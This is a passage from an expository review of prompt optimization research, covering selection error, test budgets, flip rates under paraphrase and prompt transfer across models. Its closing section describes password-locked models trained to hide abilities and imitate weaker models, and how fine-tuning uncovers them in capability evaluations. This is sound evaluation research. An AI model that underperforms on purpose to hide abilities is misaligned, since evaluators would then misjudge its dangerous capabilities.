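A seven-point gain from two questions is surprising, and luck in the final test can't explain it. Each score averages 64 answers to every question, so the standard error from random answers is only about one point, and scores rose in all four competitions. The best prompt gave general advice, telling the target to write out its unedited thoughts, including dead ends and doubts, while GEPA's prompt contained notes on a type of geometry problem.

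But the choice of questions mattered a lot. Training on question 25 alone lowered accuracy on all four competitions. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best pair raised AIME 2025 only from 35.63% to 36.98%, and every set of questions that p1 chose lowered the score on the February 2026 HMMT. Good questions also weren't enough by themselves. When GEPA used questions 1 and 23 as its training or validation set, it scored 46.72% and 46.35% on AIME 2025. Finding the questions also takes a lot of compute, since testing 16 prompts 128 times each on 30 questions requires about 61,000 runs.

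Filtering hurt on IFBench.

| Training questions | Gain in training score | IFBench test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.03 |
| All 64 | 0.15 | 39.46 |
| Best 16 | 0.18 | 37.41 |
| Best 4 | 0.25 | 35.71 |
| Best 1 | 0.38 | 35.37 |

GEPA scored 39.12 with the full set. As the number of questions fell, training scores rose more and test scores rose less. This is a limitation of the formula, which counts any difference between prompts on the chosen questions as signal, even if it wouldn't carry over to new questions. A small set has a larger signal partly because of such differences. Filtering is therefore worth trying when a search on the full set makes no progress, with a separate test of whether the result generalizes.

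### Why the winner's score is too high

A search can choose the wrong prompt, and it also overestimates the accuracy of the prompt it chooses. Statisticians call this overestimation *selection error* or the winner's curse. If each of the 50 equal prompts in the earlier example has a true accuracy of 50% and is run 100 times independently, their scores will have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of 50 scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will score about 61%.

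The bias grows slowly with the number of prompts. The highest score among ten equally good prompts would average about 58%, and the highest among 1,000 would average about 66%.

Real prompts usually do differ, so the winner tends to be better than average, though by less than its score suggests. Let *μ* be the average true accuracy of the prompts, *τ* the standard deviation of their true accuracies and *s* the standard deviation of the noise. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a prompt's true accuracy is

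$$\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(\hat r-\mu)$$

With *μ* = 50%, *τ* = 3 points and *s* = 5 points, the highest-scoring of 50 prompts will score about 63%, but its true accuracy will average 53.5%. The prompt with the highest true accuracy would average nearly 57%, so choosing the top scorer achieves only about half of the available gain, and the measured gain is almost four times the true one.

A test on new questions gives an unbiased score for the winning prompt, as long as nobody uses that test to choose again. If a developer retests five equally good prompts with 100 new runs each and reports the best score, that score will still be almost 6 points too high. The developer should also retest the seed prompt on the same questions, because its original score may have been low by chance.

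*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes searches for prompts that help models check AI-written clinical notes. The searches accepted new prompts based on results from 20 consultations. Those results improved by five to seven points, but the gains did not appear on a held-out set of 47 consultations. In the main experiment, the search accepted 15 prompts over 30 rounds. The held-out results changed by −2.3 points for one checker and +0.4 for the other, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. The researchers now release a prompt only if it scores better on held-out data.

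Letting the optimizer see the test questions is an even bigger problem. In an experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, GPT-5 classified 64 legal examples. Optimizing the prompt raised its score from 44 to 47 correct when the optimizer couldn't see those examples, and to 61 when the optimizer received them as feedback.

Selection error can be corrected for even when no clean retest exists. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) optimized the prompt of Ash, a mental health chatbot, over eight rounds. In each round they randomly assigned users to the current prompt or to one of up to three new ones. They kept the prompt with the largest rise in the share of users who returned the next day, unless it reduced safety or increased flattery. Multiplying the measured gains gave a total improvement of 29.4%. But only two rounds gave a clear result on their own, and choosing the largest gain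 each time favored lucky measurements.

They corrected each gain with the formula above, using all 19 new prompts to estimate *μ* and *τ*. The first round's gain fell from 5.91% to 1.63% because its measurement was especially noisy. The corrected total was 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. More than half of the apparent improvement was therefore probably selection error, but a real gain remained. The interval is probably a little too narrow because it treats the estimates of *μ* and *τ* as exact.

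### Dividing test runs among candidates

Since runs cost money, a search has to choose between testing many prompts roughly and testing a few well.

| Method | First test | Later tests |
|---|---|---|
| APE | Every prompt on a few questions | The best prompts on more questions |
| GEPA | Each new prompt on three questions | Every prompt that passes, on all validation questions |
| BudgetAPO | Each new prompt on a fixed set of 10 to 25 questions | None |
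| Explore More, Validate Less | Each new prompt on three questions | 20 of 100 passing prompts, on all validation questions |

APE's staged filtering saves runs by dropping weak prompts early. Suppose 49 prompts have a true accuracy of 50%, one has 55%, and the search is limited to 5,000 runs. If every prompt gets 100 runs, the better one scores highest only about 13% of the time. If instead every prompt gets 40 runs, the top ten get 100 more each, and the top two get 1,000 more each, with each round scored only on its own runs, the search still uses 5,000 runs but finds the better prompt about 21% of the time. The final comparison almost always picks the better prompt if it gets that far, but the first round eliminates it nearly 60% of the time. Staging helps more when some of the prompts are clearly bad.

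Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, designed BudgetAPO for searches of about 250 runs. It first tests the seed prompt on 16 questions to measure *σ*, the standard deviation of its scores from question to question. It then sets the number of test questions to

$$s=\left(\frac{\sigma}{0.10}\right)^2$$

which aims for a standard error of 10 points, with a minimum of ten questions. A task with *σ* = 0.48 gets 23 questions. A steadier task with *σ* = 0.23 would need only five, so it gets the minimum. With two new prompts per round, a budget of 250 runs pays for 11 rounds with ten questions but only four with 25.

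BudgetAPO tests every prompt on the same questions, which makes comparisons more precise. If *X* and *Y* are the scores of two prompts on a question, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

The covariance is positive when both prompts tend to succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the hard ones. For prompts with accuracies of 50% and 55%, a correlation of 0.6 between their results would cut the number of questions needed for a 5% chance of choosing the worse prompt from about 540 to 215. *HERO* (2026), a method for prompts that generate programs, also compares all candidates on the same 50 examples, then assigns extra ones where they seem most useful.

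Liu and colleagues tested BudgetAPO with five target models on seven benchmarks, starting from the seed prompt "You are a helpful assistant." With 250 runs, BudgetAPO averaged 63.5%, compared with 61.5% for OPRO, 59.9% for GEPA and 59.0% for the seed. GEPA returned the seed unchanged in 86% of its searches and BudgetAPO in 13%. The small budget put GEPA at a disadvantage because it was set to test the seed first on up to 300 validation questions, so it often ran out of runs before it could choose another prompt. With 1,000 runs on Gemma-4-31B, GEPA scored 71.9%, about the same as BudgetAPO's 71.6% with 250.

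The evidence that adapting to noise caused the improvement is weaker. With Gemma, using 20 questions for every task lowered the average by 1.8 points, and choosing new questions each round lowered it by 1.4. But most of both losses came from HotpotQA, and on the other six benchmarks they average only 0.6 and 0.1 points. BudgetAPO used the minimum of ten questions in all three HotpotQA searches, so its advantage over the 20-question version there probably came from having time for more rounds, not from more precise tests.

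Ten questions is very few for choosing among the 22 new prompts that 11 rounds produce. If every prompt had a 50% chance of producing a correct answer to each question, the best would score about 80% by luck. BudgetAPO's final prompts still beat the seed by an average of 4.5 points on held-out tests. This suggests that most rewrites of such a basic seed improved it, so choosing precisely among them was less important. Precise testing should matter more when the seed is already good.

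Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, leave full validation until the search is over. Their method builds a pool of 100 prompts, adding a new prompt if it beats its parent on three questions. It can generate new prompts from those in the pool without ever running the full validation test on the parents. At the end, it tests 20 of the 100 on all validation questions and returns the best. With 300 validation questions, this takes 6,000 runs, compared with 9,000 for the version of GEPA in their experiment, which had 30 full tests. Neither figure includes the runs used to build the pool.

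They tried two ways of picking the 20 prompts. The first was random, except that it always included the seed prompt. The second used a small neural network trained to predict a prompt's score from its text, and favored prompts unlike those already tested. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks.

| Target | Seed | GEPA | Random 20 | Predicted 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.4 | 43.0 | 45.2 | 45.7 |
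| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.4 | 21.3 | 22.0 | 22.8 |

The largest gain over the seed was 11.2 points, for Qwen on HotpotQA, although GEPA gained 10.3 there. The predictor beat random choice in five of ten comparisons and lost the other five, which isn't surprising because it had at most 19 scores to learn from. Random choice lowered two scores, Llama's on IFBench from 31.0 to 28.1 and Qwen's on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 25.2 to 24.6. The seed was among the 20 prompts both times, so a worse prompt must have matched or beaten it in validation.

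That can easily happen with 300 questions. If 20 prompts all had a true accuracy of 50% and their scores were independent, the highest score would be about five points too high. Testing fewer prompts in full reduces this error and requires fewer model calls, but makes it more likely that the best prompt in the pool never gets tested.

### Prompts that grow during a search

Selection error can build up inside a single prompt when an editor keeps adding rules and the search retains those that raise the training score. Zhu and colleagues saw this when they tested SAGE on benchmarks before using it on the chatbot. SAGE is a team of agents that write and run code to find patterns in the target model's errors, check each suspected cause and revise the prompt. Zhu and colleagues compared it with a simpler search, which gives the editor a summary of the errors and asks for a better prompt, and with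 an evolutionary search that also combines prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the prompts in all three, and DeepSeek-V3.1 was the target.

On FiNER, where the target labels items in financial documents, SAGE kept adding rules for telling similar labels apart. Its prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens, while those of the other two methods levelled off near 3,000. SAGE reached the highest training accuracy but scored 76.5% on the test, compared with 77.5% for the simplest search. With 441 test questions, a one-point gap is weak evidence that SAGE's prompt was worse, but the disappearance of its training lead is stronger evidence that it overfit.

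More analysis doesn't always produce longer prompts. On AppWorld, where an agent carries out tasks in simulated apps, SAGE's prompts were the shortest, at about 1,500 tokens. SAGE scored 79.2%, the evolutionary search 79.8% and the simplest search 78.0%. On a task about financial formulas, SAGE led by one percentage point, or two of the 200 test questions. These tests are too small to rank the three methods, so a developer could reasonably start with the simplest.

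Even a validation set that the editor never sees may be too small for choosing reliably between prompts. When Li and colleagues ran their agent on AIME, one set of additions to the prompt raised training accuracy from 60% to 66.7%, but validation accuracy was 50.2%, slightly below the original prompt's 51.1%. The agent eventually submitted a prompt that it had never validated. That prompt scored 52.0% on the test, while the prompt with the highest validation score got 49.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent's understanding of what generalizes was a better guide than validation scores, but the two test scores differ by only 4 of 150 answers.

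### How often a search beats its starting prompt

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, ran six prompt-search methods, including APE, OPRO and EvoPrompt, three times each on four tasks. Claude Haiku was the target model, and each search used 20 training questions. Of the 72 resulting prompts, 49% scored below the plain prompt.

If no search had any effect, about half of the results would still fall below the plain prompt, so the 49% could be due to chance alone. It could also reflect a mixture of real improvements and real damage. All the searches on a task share the same baseline, so an unluckily low score for the plain prompt would make every method look good.

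The failure rate also seems to differ between tasks. On HelpSteer2, a dataset for training models that rate answers, all six methods improved on the plain prompt, by up to 6.8 points. If every search succeeded there, the average implies that about 65% of searches on the other three tasks failed. The paper's conclusion, however, gives 49% as the failure rate for those three tasks alone, so the true figure is uncertain. With only 20 training questions, many of these searches could barely have distinguished a good prompt from a bad one, so the result may not apply to searches with hundreds of questions.

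Larger searches fail too, though usually less often. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), which followed an analysis plan fixed in advance, found no improvement on the test in 17 of 54 searches. Thirteen of those were on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark where the original prompt already scored 90.8%. Scores rose substantially on two question-answering tasks. On each, at least 90% of answers from the original prompt had broken a strict format rule. Lesort and colleagues ran 141 searches on chess puzzles, in which two of the methods lowered accuracy more often than they raised it. Most of the gain from the method with the largest average gain came from one target model.

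*Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) compares six ways of optimizing prompts for recent reasoning models and finds no significant gain in accuracy. All six tied on 190 very hard academic questions. A test of that size could miss a gain of a few points, but the result gives a developer little reason to pay for a search. The paper criticizes optimizers for releasing the best-scoring prompt without comparing it with the original on the same questions. That comparison would also catch most of the harmful prompts in the other studies, and the developer could then keep the original.

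Zhang and colleagues suggest checking whether a prompt search is likely to help before running it. They conclude that optimization helps only when the task rewards an output format that the model can produce but doesn't use by default, and they offer a ten-minute test for this. Only one of their four tasks showed a consistent benefit, so the rule needs more testing, although the format failures in the question-answering tasks fit it. Any such test has to use the intended target model. On HelpSteer2, all six methods helped Claude Haiku, but five of them lowered the average score of Amazon's Nova Lite.

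## How the effect of wording changes across phrasings, tasks and models

A prompt that helps Claude Haiku can hurt Nova Lite. An edit can help on one task and hurt on another, and a paraphrase can change a model's answer even on the same task. Each of these effects needs separate evidence, because a model might give the same answer under every paraphrase while its successor still needs different instructions.

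### Flip rates

The *flip rate* is the share of answers that change when a paraphrase replaces the original prompt. For question *i* and *K* paraphrases, it is

$$\text{flip}_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_i^{(k)}\neq\hat y_i^{(0)}\big]$$

where the answer marked (0) comes from the original prompt and the answer marked (*k*) from paraphrase *k*. If a model says "yes" under the original and "yes", "no" and "yes" under three paraphrases, its flip rate on that question is one third.

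*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks as exposed to automation or not. When GPT-5.4 reworded the instructions in three ways, 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of 1,000 labels stayed the same, so an average of 13.3% changed.

A flip can correct an error as well as cause one, so a high flip rate doesn't imply low accuracy. Some answers would also have changed without any rewording, though Faghih and colleagues usually found more disagreement between wordings than between repeated runs of the same prompt.

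### How sensitive current models are

Early work concentrated on formatting. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) recounts findings from 2024 that neutral reformatting could move models by up to eight places on a leaderboard, and that a format's success with one model was a poor predictor of its success with another. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), GPT-3 was very sensitive to the order of worked examples, while later models are more sensitive to phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools.

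Current models can still react strongly to changes in wording. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how structurally novel a model's outputs are, includes five rewordings (A to E) of the original prompt.

| Wording | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.26 | 3.20 | 3.07 | 2.16 |
| A | 6.57 | 5.40 | 4.10 | 3.43 |
| B | 3.80 | 3.80 | 2.53 | 2.00 |
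| C | 4.50 | 5.07 | 5.07 | 2.27 |
| D | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.13 | 2.97 |
| E | 3.93 | 4.13 | 4.27 | 1.80 |

GPT-6 Astra has the highest score of these four under wording E and the lowest under D. Wording probably matters more for open-ended invention than for questions with one right answer, but flips are common on those questions too. In *PSF-Med* (2026), a test with questions about medical images, the flip rate was 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Those figures come from the 500 questions that caused the most flips across models, so the models' usual rates are probably lower. *Brittlebench* found that changing individual words and adding context lowered Claude Opus 4.5's performance about as much as it lowered open models' performance.

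Larger models are often less sensitive to wording, but not always. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that larger size and long reasoning both made answers more consistent, though many answers still changed. In contrast, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that among models that judge robots' behavior from images, sensitivity to wording tended to rise with size in two model families, and turning on reasoning increased it in both models where this was tested.

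Some behavior seems robust to rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 decision prompts with paraphrases that two judges had accepted as equivalent, and found no statistically reliable change in how often four models put protecting a subject first. But it compared overall rates, so flips in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

### Searching for stable prompts

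A search can try to reduce flips directly. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, did this for models that read medical records. Vendors and hospitals often put their own prompts around the same model, so a prompt that one team has validated may become unreliable after another team rewords it. Their search maximizes

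$$J(p)=\lambda_1\,\mathrm{Acc}(p)-\lambda_2\,\mathrm{Flip}(p)$$

where the λs set how much accuracy and stability count. In each round, a model paraphrases the current prompt and the search measures the flip rate. An optimizer then reads some wrong answers and some that flipped, and proposes new prompts. The search accepts the best one if it raises *J*.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared a search for accuracy alone with one that weighted accuracy and stability equally (both λs at 0.5). They used three target models on three tasks: deciding whether a patient's chart supports a request, deciding whether a model's response is correct, and finding the documented subtype of multiple sclerosis. The table gives percentages for four of the nine model-task combinations and the average of all nine.

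| Target and task | Accuracy, accuracy-only search | Accuracy, joint search | Flip rate, accuracy-only search | Flip rate, joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Maverick, chart support | 63.3 | 52.7 | 30.9 | 3.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, correct response | 58.0 | 53.3 | 45.3 | 26.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, correct response | 68.0 | 65.3 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, disease subtype | 83.3 | 84.0 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
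| Average of all nine | 71.7 | 68.0 | 20.8 | 13.4 |

The joint search lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine combinations, but it also lowered accuracy in seven.

On chart support, the objective *J* was higher for Llama's stable prompts (0.25) than for its more accurate ones (0.16). If a prompt made Llama answer "yes" to everything, its answers would never flip, and it would also score 0.25 if half of the correct answers were "yes". Setting a minimum accuracy would rule out such prompts.

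These experiments are small: each search used 50 examples, apparently both to choose prompts and to report their accuracy, so a difference of four percentage points is two answers. Still, searching for accuracy alone doesn't seem to be enough, because prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates on Llama 3 70B.

### Edits that help one task and not another

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for kinds of edit that help on some tasks and hurt on others. They collected 19,803 comparisons of a prompt before and after one step of a search, using three optimizers (MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA), five models (including GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B) and 11 benchmarks. The main analysis covers only the 2,095 comparisons from MIPROv2. They used the other 17,708 as a rougher check on whether the effects had the same direction.

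GPT-4o rated every prompt on 12 features, such as clarity and the amount of irrelevant text. With five groups of tasks, that made 60 tests. Each test estimates

$$\bar Y_1-\bar Y_0,\qquad \bar Y_t=\frac{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t}w_iY_i}{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t}w_i}$$

Here *Y* is the change in accuracy after an edit, and *T* is 1 if the edit raised the feature and 0 if it didn't. The weights *w* make the starting prompts in the two groups more similar. If half of all edits add irrelevant text but only a tenth of the edits to short prompts do, each edit that adds irrelevant text to a short prompt gets a weight of 5.

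Eleven of the 60 tests had a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about three. Two remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. The change in accuracy was 6.0 points lower for edits that added irrelevant or redundant text than for other edits, and 6.2 points higher for edits that told the model to monitor its own reasoning. Both results are for the "sequential" task group. Gong and Wen write that every finding involves at least two datasets, but their breakdown lists only one dataset for these two results, a puzzle about joining the last letters of words.

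The other 58 tests don't establish which edits suit which tasks. Some of the nine that failed the correction may reflect real effects, but we can't tell which. The 58 tests also don't show that the remaining features make no difference, since a modest effect could easily go undetected.

Two more associations held up in a separate set of 15 tests on inserted phrases. Phrases such as "make sure to" were associated with arithmetic results that were 10.3 points worse, mostly because of one dataset, and requests to be brief were associated with logic results that were 8.3 points worse.

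Even these four associations don't show that the edits caused the changes. Optimizers may add "make sure to" mainly when a prompt is already performing poorly, and they often change several things at once. The weights can correct only for what the researchers measured. Gong and Wen's own small experiment gave a very different result from the logs. In the logs, phrases about step-by-step reasoning were associated with slightly worse arithmetic, though not reliably. When Gong and Wen added a structured version of these phrases to a small model's prompt, its accuracy on 25 GSM8K questions rose from 28% to 60%.

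The supporting evidence is also mixed. Gong and Wen use word count as a rough proxy for irrelevant text, but longer prompts were associated with better results on the letter puzzle. They also tried to use the associations to predict which types of task an optimizer would improve, but their predictions for unseen types were worse than chance.

An improvement may not carry over even between closely related tasks. Lesort and colleagues took prompts that had improved three models' performance on chess puzzles and used them when the models played short games against Stockfish, a chess engine. The average quality of the models' moves didn't improve significantly.

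### Rules that stopped helping

Whether a prompt works for a second model depends partly on whether that model makes the errors the prompt was written to prevent. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, gave three OpenAI models the same rules for GSM8K's word problems. Under these rules, the model had to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and not apply common sense. The table shows accuracy in percent.

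| Prompt | GPT-4o mini, 100 questions | GPT-4o, 100 questions | GPT-5, 100 questions | GPT-5, 1,317 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86 | 88 | 97 | 94.0 |
| "Let's think step-by-step" | 91 | 93 | 99 | 96.4 |
| Rules | 93 | 97 | 97 | 94.0 |

Khan calls this reversal the "Prompting Inversion" and argues that the rules kept GPT-4o from adding false assumptions but made GPT-5 too literal. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than a one-year-old phone. The expected reading is two years old, but GPT-5 took it to be three when given the rules.

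The evidence for the inversion is stronger for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. On the full benchmark, GPT-5 made 79 errors with the rules and 48 with the step-by-step prompt, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. GPT-4o's advantage from the rules is three errors against seven, which could well be chance. GPT-5 also did no worse with the rules than with no instructions. Khan's explanation rests on a handful of examples, including one described as an error even though GPT-4o reached the right answer.

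A language model that edits prompts may add rules to correct the target model's errors. When a developer replaces the target model, those rules stay in the prompt even if the new model doesn't make those errors.

### What happens when prompts move between models

*Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2026) makes many more comparisons. Faisal and colleagues ran four small models (two Qwen3 and two Gemma 4) with and without a reasoning step. They gave the cases where reasoning changed the result to larger GPT models, which used them to write short advice, such as to trace a program on its actual inputs. They then tested the advice derived from each small model on the other three. The table gives the average gain over the original prompt, in percentage points.

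| Task | Model's own advice | Another model's advice | Transfers that helped | Transfers that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's exceptions | 6.0 | 4.4 | 48 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Writing programs | 3.6 | 2.7 | 34 of 48 | 9 of 48 |
| Predicting a program's input | 3.5 | −0.7 | 32 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.8 | −0.7 | 34 of 60 | 25 of 60 |

Overall, a model gained 3.5 points from its own advice and 1.3 from another model's. Advice from the larger Gemma model raised the smaller one's accuracy by 4.2 points on average, while advice from the smaller model lowered the larger one's accuracy by 2.4.

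The overlap between two models' failures barely predicted the gain from transferred advice, so it is of little use to a developer who wants to check in advance whether the models can share prompts. Transferred advice fixed 47% of the answers that only the receiving model had got wrong but 21% of those that both models had got wrong, perhaps because the questions both models got wrong are hard.

Results in chess were similarly mixed. Lesort and colleagues tried prompts from seven models on other models, and 31 of the 49 transfers helped and 16 hurt. The prompt optimized for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest players, improved all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any search run on DeepSeek itself had achieved on average. The prompt that most improved its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of the other seven worse. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved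 system prompts among 11 models on a test of logical inference and found that transfers lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average.

Other studies had more success transferring prompts between models. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trained a prompt writer with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target. The resulting prompts also raised the scores of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro from 72.5% to 80% and the weaker Flash-Lite from 42.5% to 47.5%, though only on one task and within one model family. Cheng, Li and colleagues, in *S2LPP*, found that models of different sizes tend to prefer the same prompts for answering questions, so a small model can help choose prompts for a large one. Prompts can also transfer between different companies' models, as when GEPA prompts optimized for Qwen3 8B helped GPT-4.1 mini.

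*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened sets of worked examples for six models and found that the shortened prompts usually worked on the other models too, but one shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B worked on none of the others.

The content of a prompt may explain some of this variation. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that instructions about meaning transfer reliably between models, while provider-specific formatting and rules that enforce an output structure need adapting. That fits Faisal and colleagues' advice on exceptions, which is mostly checks that any model could carry out.

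### Repairing a prompt for a new model

A transferred prompt can help a model and still be worse than one found for it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, measure this shortfall, the *transfer gap*:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{Acc}(M_t,p^*_s)-\mathrm{Acc}(M_t,p^*_t)$$

Here *M*ₜ is the new target model, *p*\*ₛ is the best prompt found for the old model and *p*\*ₜ is the best found for the new one. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the best prompt for GPT-5 scored 68.7% with Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama's own best prompt scored 79.5%, a gap of −10.8 points. The gap was only −2.4 points when Llama's best prompt was used with GPT-5.

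PromptBridge tries to close the gap without searching for a new prompt for every task. It first searches for good prompts for the old and new models on a set of practice tasks. GPT-5 then describes how the two models' prompts differ and uses that description to rewrite the old model's prompt for a new task. The table gives the average accuracy (%) on five programming benchmarks after switching from GPT-4o to each of three target models.

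| Prompt | o3 | o4-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's prompt, unchanged | 63.5 | 65.1 | 37.2 |
| Rewritten by a GPT-5 prompt tool | 62.7 | 67.8 | 40.6 |
| GEPA | 65.1 | 69.5 | 22.6 |
| PromptBridge | 69.0 | 70.7 | 42.6 |

PromptBridge beat the unchanged prompt in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, though another method sometimes did better than both. It was less reliable when Llama replaced GPT-4o in only one role of a multi-agent system. With Llama as the planner, PromptBridge's prompt scored 87.2%, compared with 92.1% for the unchanged prompt.

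Wang and colleagues describe GPT-4o's prompt as close to a default, so part of the improvement may come from better prompts in general rather than a better fit to the new model. Testing the rewritten prompts on GPT-4o would help separate the two. If they helped GPT-4o just as much, PromptBridge would be improving prompts without adapting them to the new model.

### Why the optimizer has to test

The GPT-5 tool in that comparison had no record of which prompts had worked for the new target. On one set of competition problems, its rewrite lowered o3's accuracy from 48.6% to 31.9%. PromptBridge, which also used GPT-5 but gave it the results of earlier searches, raised o3's accuracy to 56.4%. GPT-5 can probably write a sensible programming prompt with or without those results, but the prompt's effect on accuracy depends on o3.

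An optimizer's prior knowledge can cover some effects of wording, such as the general advice that a model should work through a problem before answering. It is a poor guide to whether a particular target model will read a rule too literally or follow an added instruction. The target models Ma and colleagues tested often didn't follow added instructions. Even when the same model is both optimizer and target, it may not be able to predict how it will respond to a prompt.

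Testing prompts on a different model from the one that will use them can lead a search to pick the wrong prompt. Suppose prompt X raises the old model's score by six points, three from advice that helps any model and three from wording that happens to suit that model. Prompt Y raises it by four points, all from general advice. A search on the old model picks X. If the model-specific wording lowers the new model's score by two points, X gains only one point there, while Y would have gained four. The harder a search selects for success on one model, the more it may favor such wording, which could be why Flash Lite's chess prompt transferred so badly.

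Testing a prompt on the intended model can also mislead if the task is different. GEPA chose its prompts on separate training problems. With Llama, those prompts scored 36.0% and 25.9% on the two easier programming benchmarks, compared with 68.7% and 65.6% for the unchanged prompt. These two results are the main reason for GEPA's low average with Llama.

Results from another model can still help narrow the choice of prompts. If preferences are as consistent across models as Cheng and colleagues report, researchers can use a small model to discard many weak prompts with little compute. They still need to test the remaining prompts on the target model and task before making a final choice.

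## What a failed prompt search says about a model's abilities

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find security flaws in software. A long prompt search produces hundreds of prompts, and the model fails under all of them. It is tempting to conclude that the model lacks the ability, but that conclusion needs three premises:

1. If the model has the ability, some prompt brings it out.
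2. If such a prompt exists, the search writes one.
3. If the search writes one, the scorer recognizes it.

If all three assumptions hold, a failed search shows that the model lacks the ability. Otherwise, the search may have missed it.

### Abilities whose prompt nobody knows

Whether every ability has a prompt depends partly on what it means to have an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model *possesses* a capability if it does the task well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. If the task is translating French words, a prompt can reasonably tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. This definition makes the first premise true automatically, but it excludes abilities that a little fine-tuning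 would bring out and no prompt would.

Sometimes the missing prompt is obvious. *Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) found no problem solved by divine intervention or unexplained coincidence in 300 stories and pieces of advice from three frontier models, though the same models gave examples of such solutions in 80–87% of trials when asked for them. Greenblatt and colleagues instead made the prompt very hard to guess, by training models to answer well only when it contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For programming, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to copy the poor answers of the much smaller Pythia-1B unless it saw the password, so an evaluator without the password would see a model that programs badly.

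If a password were eight random lowercase letters and only an exact match worked, there would be about 209 billion possibilities. A search that tried 1,600 of them would have about a 1 in 130 million chance of success. Earlier scores would not guide the search, because a prompt with seven correct letters would score no better than one with none.

In a case like this, the ability and a prompt that elicits it both exist, and only the second premise fails. But we don't know how these models would respond to a prompt search. Greenblatt and colleagues tested fine-tuning, and they consider their models poorly suited to testing prompting methods because they did nothing to make the models resist such methods. Some ordinary prompt might have worked too.

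### What fine-tuning can find

Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the locked abilities by fine-tuning the models on good answers, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model can learn much less from one letter than from a full solution.

One solution can't teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. The effect also spread to problems unlike the training examples. Models trained on one area of mathematics did about as well on the others, and unlocking one ability could unlock another that had a different password.

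The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed far below their hidden level of ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which used training examples from an earlier version of Claude.

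The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write good examples but a program can grade answers. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and explaining bugs. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model solved so few problems that there was little to reward. A model locked to produce random text learned nothing.

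Natural abilities may be harder to recover than these planted ones. The researchers trained the original models to do the tasks well just before locking them, which may have made the abilities easier to recover. In a toy experiment, small networks that had been locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

A short fine-tuning run is still a useful check on a prompt search. If the search fails but fine-tuning on a handful of examples succeeds, the search almost certainly missed an ability the model already had. If both fail, the model is more likely to lack the ability, provided the examples were good. Success after thousands of examples is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model the ability.

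### Facts that models hold but don't state

A model can also hold information that it almost never states. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or made a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. They trained it on other questions, so it had to rely on what the model held about each new fact.

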